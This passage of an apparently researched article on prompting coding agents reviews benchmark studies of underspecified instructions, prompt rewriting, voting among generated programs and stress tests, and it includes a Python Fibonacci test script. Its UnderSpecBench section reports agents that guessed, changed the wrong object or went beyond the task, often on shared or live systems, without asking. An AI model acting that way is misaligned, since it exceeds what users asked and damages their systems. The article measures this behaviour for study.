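Only the instruction varied, and the agents worked without asking for permission at each step. A script compared the system before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent changed the intended object and nothing else. It was an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

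| Agent and model | Safe success | Overstep | Overstep, as a share of runs in which the agent acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

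Ji and colleagues conclude that missing detail leads agents to guess more often than to fail. Their abstract reports oversteps in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it acted in 83% of runs, while the two Haiku agents acted in fewer than half.

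A vague reference to the object did by far the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share of safe successes changed as follows:

| What varied | Mildest version | Most extreme version |
|---|---|---|
| Precision about the object | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Clarity about the action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Possible damage | 42.4% | 43.0% |

When an instruction fits several branches equally well, any choice is a guess, so the 8.6% figure is not surprising. The agents' lack of caution is more worrying. They acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

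The software around the model also affected how often it asked the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking users, but they did not test this.

UnderSpecBench is a harsh test, since real users can usually stop an agent. It also did not test the strongest models available, and it covers commands rather than algorithms. Still, Claude Code asked far fewer questions in Ong and Vikati's study, where the requests named no tool. Users who want an agent to ask questions may have to tell it to, for example by having it list the choices it would otherwise make on its own.

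### Rewriting the prompt automatically

Software can try to improve a problem description without asking the user. *From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli and colleagues, 2026) presents rules for rewriting programming problems without adding information. One rule replaces mathematical symbols with plain English, so that "1 ≤ N" becomes "N is at least 1". Others add a short explanation after a technical term or replace a function's name with a neutral one.

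A search refined the rules, starting from six that the researchers had written by hand. In each of ten rounds, GPT-5 mini looked at which problems the current rules had fixed or broken and proposed changes. Other changes deleted a rule or merged two sets. The search usually kept a new set only if it led to more solved problems than the previous set on a fresh batch.

The researchers applied the finished rules to problems that a model had failed. The table gives the number of solved problems out of 300 from LiveCodeBench:

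| Model | Original prompt | After the model corrects its own program | After rewriting by the rules | After rewriting from the error, then by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 106 | 115 | 129 | 145 |
| Codestral 22B | 110 | 125 | 151 | 159 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 228 | 248 | 254 | 260 |

The combined method in the last column had two attempts at each failed problem, while self-correction had one, so the combined method's lead looks larger than it is. The rules alone also had one attempt and still did better than self-correction.

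Some of the rules' gain would come from any rewording, because a second attempt with different text sometimes succeeds by chance. In the earlier LiveCodeBench experiment, vaguer wording alone fixed about 12 failures per model for every 300 problems. The rules fixed 23, 41 and 26 failures. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the gain is not all due to chance.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also used the rules found by the search on Codestral, so they were not specific to one model. Akli and colleagues report that four kinds of rule appeared in every search, across two models and two benchmarks. But all the searches started from the same six handwritten rules, which may explain much of the agreement. When the researchers started with no rules, the search again found the rule about mathematical symbols, but the resulting set did not help on new problems.

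In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) studied what had to change in a prompt for a model to solve a task it had failed. They collected tasks that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B or DeepSeek Coder V2 had failed in all ten attempts. They then gave the model the test errors and up to five rounds to correct its program. If it succeeded, it rewrote the original prompt, and the researchers checked whether the new prompt led to a working program in at least one of ten attempts. The new prompt did so for 690 of 2,369 failures, or 29%.

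The researchers compared the old and new prompts by hand and derived ten guidelines. These are the shares of 627 successful rewrites in which each appeared:

| Guideline | Share |
|---|---|
| Explain the algorithm or define the terms it needs | 57% |
| Specify the format of inputs and outputs, including special cases | 44% |
| Add examples | 24% |
| State what must be true of the result | 23% |
| Name the packages and what each is for | 19% |
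| Specify errors and their messages | 12% |
| Use "must" instead of "should" | 9% |
| State what must be true of the input | 7% |
| Use one name for each variable | 3% |
| Replace "otherwise" with the actual condition | 1% |

One original prompt asked for a decimal number to be converted to binary. The rewrite added that negative numbers need a minus sign and that zero should return "0". Another prompt asked whether a number has an even count of divisors, and the rewrite added an instruction to search for divisors only up to the square root. The rewriting therefore changed how the program should work as well as what it should do.

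The shares do not measure how much each guideline helps, because Midolo and colleagues never applied the guidelines one at a time and the model that rewrote each prompt had already seen a correct program. They removed rewrites that contained code or details that could only be known from the tests, but such a model will still tend to describe the algorithm. The guidelines that mainly concern wording are at the bottom of the table, which fits the study of student prompts, where missing facts mattered more than wording.

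### Choosing among several programs

Once the model has written code, a tool can generate more programs from the same request and compare them. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool called DiffCodeGen that does this without any existing tests:

1. The model writes 18 programs for the task.
2. A fuzzer, which is software that generates inputs automatically, runs one of the programs for a minute and keeps inputs that reach new parts of its code.
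3. All 18 programs run on these inputs. The distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which their results differ.
4. The tool sorts the programs into two groups by distance and returns the most central program of the larger group.

The researchers tried three ways of getting 18 programs. They sent the same prompt 18 times, or they sent 18 reworded versions, some with a greeting, a joke or a remark about the weather, and others with an added demand for efficiency. They also used beam search, in which the model extends the 18 most probable unfinished programs side by side. Beam search was possible only on the two Qwen models that the researchers ran themselves, where it raised the pass rate slightly less than the other methods did. These are the pass rates on LiveCodeBench problems with repeated and reworded prompts:

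| Model | One program | Same prompt 18 times | 18 reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4% | 38.9% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 54.4% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.6% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.5% | 91.2% | 91.4% |

Rewording the prompt did not help more than repeating it. He and colleagues ran everything three times on a later set of problems, and repetition was 0.9 to 1.6 points better on average. Most of the gain came from the first few programs. With GPT-4.1 nano, the pass rate rose from 47.4% with one program to 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18.

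The method assumes that the largest group is right. Suppose that a description has two possible readings and that each program independently follows the wrong one with probability 0.3. A majority of nine programs will then be wrong only about 10% of the time. But if the probability is 0.7, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single program. If every program follows the wrong reading, comparing them won't reveal the ambiguity.

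He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that the assumption holds for the vast majority of tasks. Their evidence comes from contest problems with long, precise descriptions. Richter and Papadakis found that when descriptions are unclear, a model's programs often all share the same wrong behaviour. Voting therefore helps against random mistakes, but catching errors caused by a misleading description requires a person who knows what the program is for.

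### A stress test

Grouping by output also doesn't separate a fast program from a slow one unless the inputs are large. A stress test supplies such inputs. The following example checks the Fibonacci programs from the beginning, with the function saved in a file called `solution.py`:

```python
import multiprocessing
from solution import fib

def check(n):
    assert [fib(0), fib(1), fib(2)] == [0, 1, 1]
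    assert fib(n - 1) * fib(n + 1) - fib(n) ** 2 == (-1) ** n

if __name__ == "__main__":
    for n in [20, 90, 5000]:
        run = multiprocessing.Process(target=check, args=(n,))
        run.start()
        run.join(5)
        if run.is_alive():
            run.kill()
            print(n, "too slow")
        else:
            print(n, "passed" if run.exitcode == 0 else "failed")
```

The first `assert` covers the smallest inputs, where most of the faulty matrix programs in Narula and colleagues' experiment went wrong. The second checks that the product of a Fibonacci number's two neighbours differs from the number's square by 1. This holds throughout the sequence, so the tester doesn't need to look up F(5000). For F(6) = 8, for example, the neighbours are 5 and 13, and 5 × 13 − 8² = 1. Each size runs in a separate process, which the script stops after five seconds.

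| Program | n = 20 | n = 90 | n = 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive recursion | Passed | Too slow | Failed |
| Memoized recursion | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Bottom-up table | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Two variables | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Matrix exponentiation | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Golden-ratio formula | Passed | Failed | Failed |

At n = 5000, both recursive programs exceed Python's limit on nested calls, and the golden-ratio formula is already too imprecise at 90.

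The input sizes tested should match the program's intended use. If a site for students never computes anything beyond F(90), the failure of memoized recursion at n = 5000 doesn't matter. Measuring memory as well as time would reveal differences that a time limit misses. The bottom-up table passes every size here, but for n = 200,000 it would hold about 1.7 gigabytes of numbers, while the two-variable loop would hold only the latest two.

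Some choices don't show up in any of these measurements. The `eval` shortcut for arithmetic expressions is fast and usually gives the right answer, so someone has to look for it in the code. A short script can search the syntax tree of every new program for `eval` and reject any that contain it. This kind of check is more dependable than another line in the instruction file for rules that agents repeatedly ignore, if the script is correct. Voria and colleagues' experience with faulty scripts is a reason to test it on a few programs that break the rule and a few that follow it.

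For choices that are harder to detect automatically, the reviewer can ask the assistant to name the method it used, the method's running time and the largest input it expects. The answers take less time to read than the code, and a reviewer whose table has five million rows will easily notice an expected input of 1,000. The answers can be wrong, so the stress test is still necessary.

### The dispute over prompt engineering

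Asked in a summer 2026 interview whether people still need prompt engineering, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said that the skill is now "less about prompt engineering" and more about giving Claude a task that seems slightly too hard, along with a way to check its own work. He called checking "probably the single most important thing that people do not get right". Cherny appeared to dismiss most of these controls, but the headline of Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important* goes further than the answers the article quotes.

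Cherny's example was a request to rewrite Claude's desktop app in Swift, Apple's programming language. The prompt told Claude to run the old app, take screenshots, compare them pixel by pixel with the new version, and keep going until it was done. Cherny presented this as a simple prompt, and it contains no special phrases, but it specifies the language, the app to copy, the test and when to stop. Short specifications of this kind helped in the other experiments.

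Cherny was criticizing experienced engineers who try to make the model do a task exactly as they would. He still recommended better prompting, or a skill, where the model struggles. 虎嗅网's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, also reports his advice to delete custom instructions every six months and restore them only where the model keeps failing.

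Several findings support him. Anthropic removed most of a long system prompt without a measurable loss, and according to the Chinese account, the model did better in some tests with the shorter prompt. Instruction files barely changed the success rate in Gloaguen and colleagues' study. Expert roles did not improve the code of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and 18 reworded prompts were no better than one prompt repeated 18 times. Cherny works for Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, but much of this evidence comes from elsewhere.

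The evidence on the other side mostly concerns missing information. Agents in UnderSpecBench rarely did the right thing when the instruction did not identify what to act on, and adding a phrase such as "be careful" would not have told them which branch to delete. This result is consistent with Cherny's view if prompt engineering means finding effective phrases, but contradicts it if the term includes deciding what the model needs to know.

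The cue experiments are the main difficulty for Cherny's position, because a single line about memory or speed changed the algorithm while the programs still passed. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may be weaker now. But the evidence that phrasing matters less consists almost entirely of success rates, which would not show a change of algorithm in programs that pass. Cherny's remedy has the same gap, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison accepts any Swift program that draws the right picture, however much memory it uses. A user who cares about memory would have to include a memory limit in the check.
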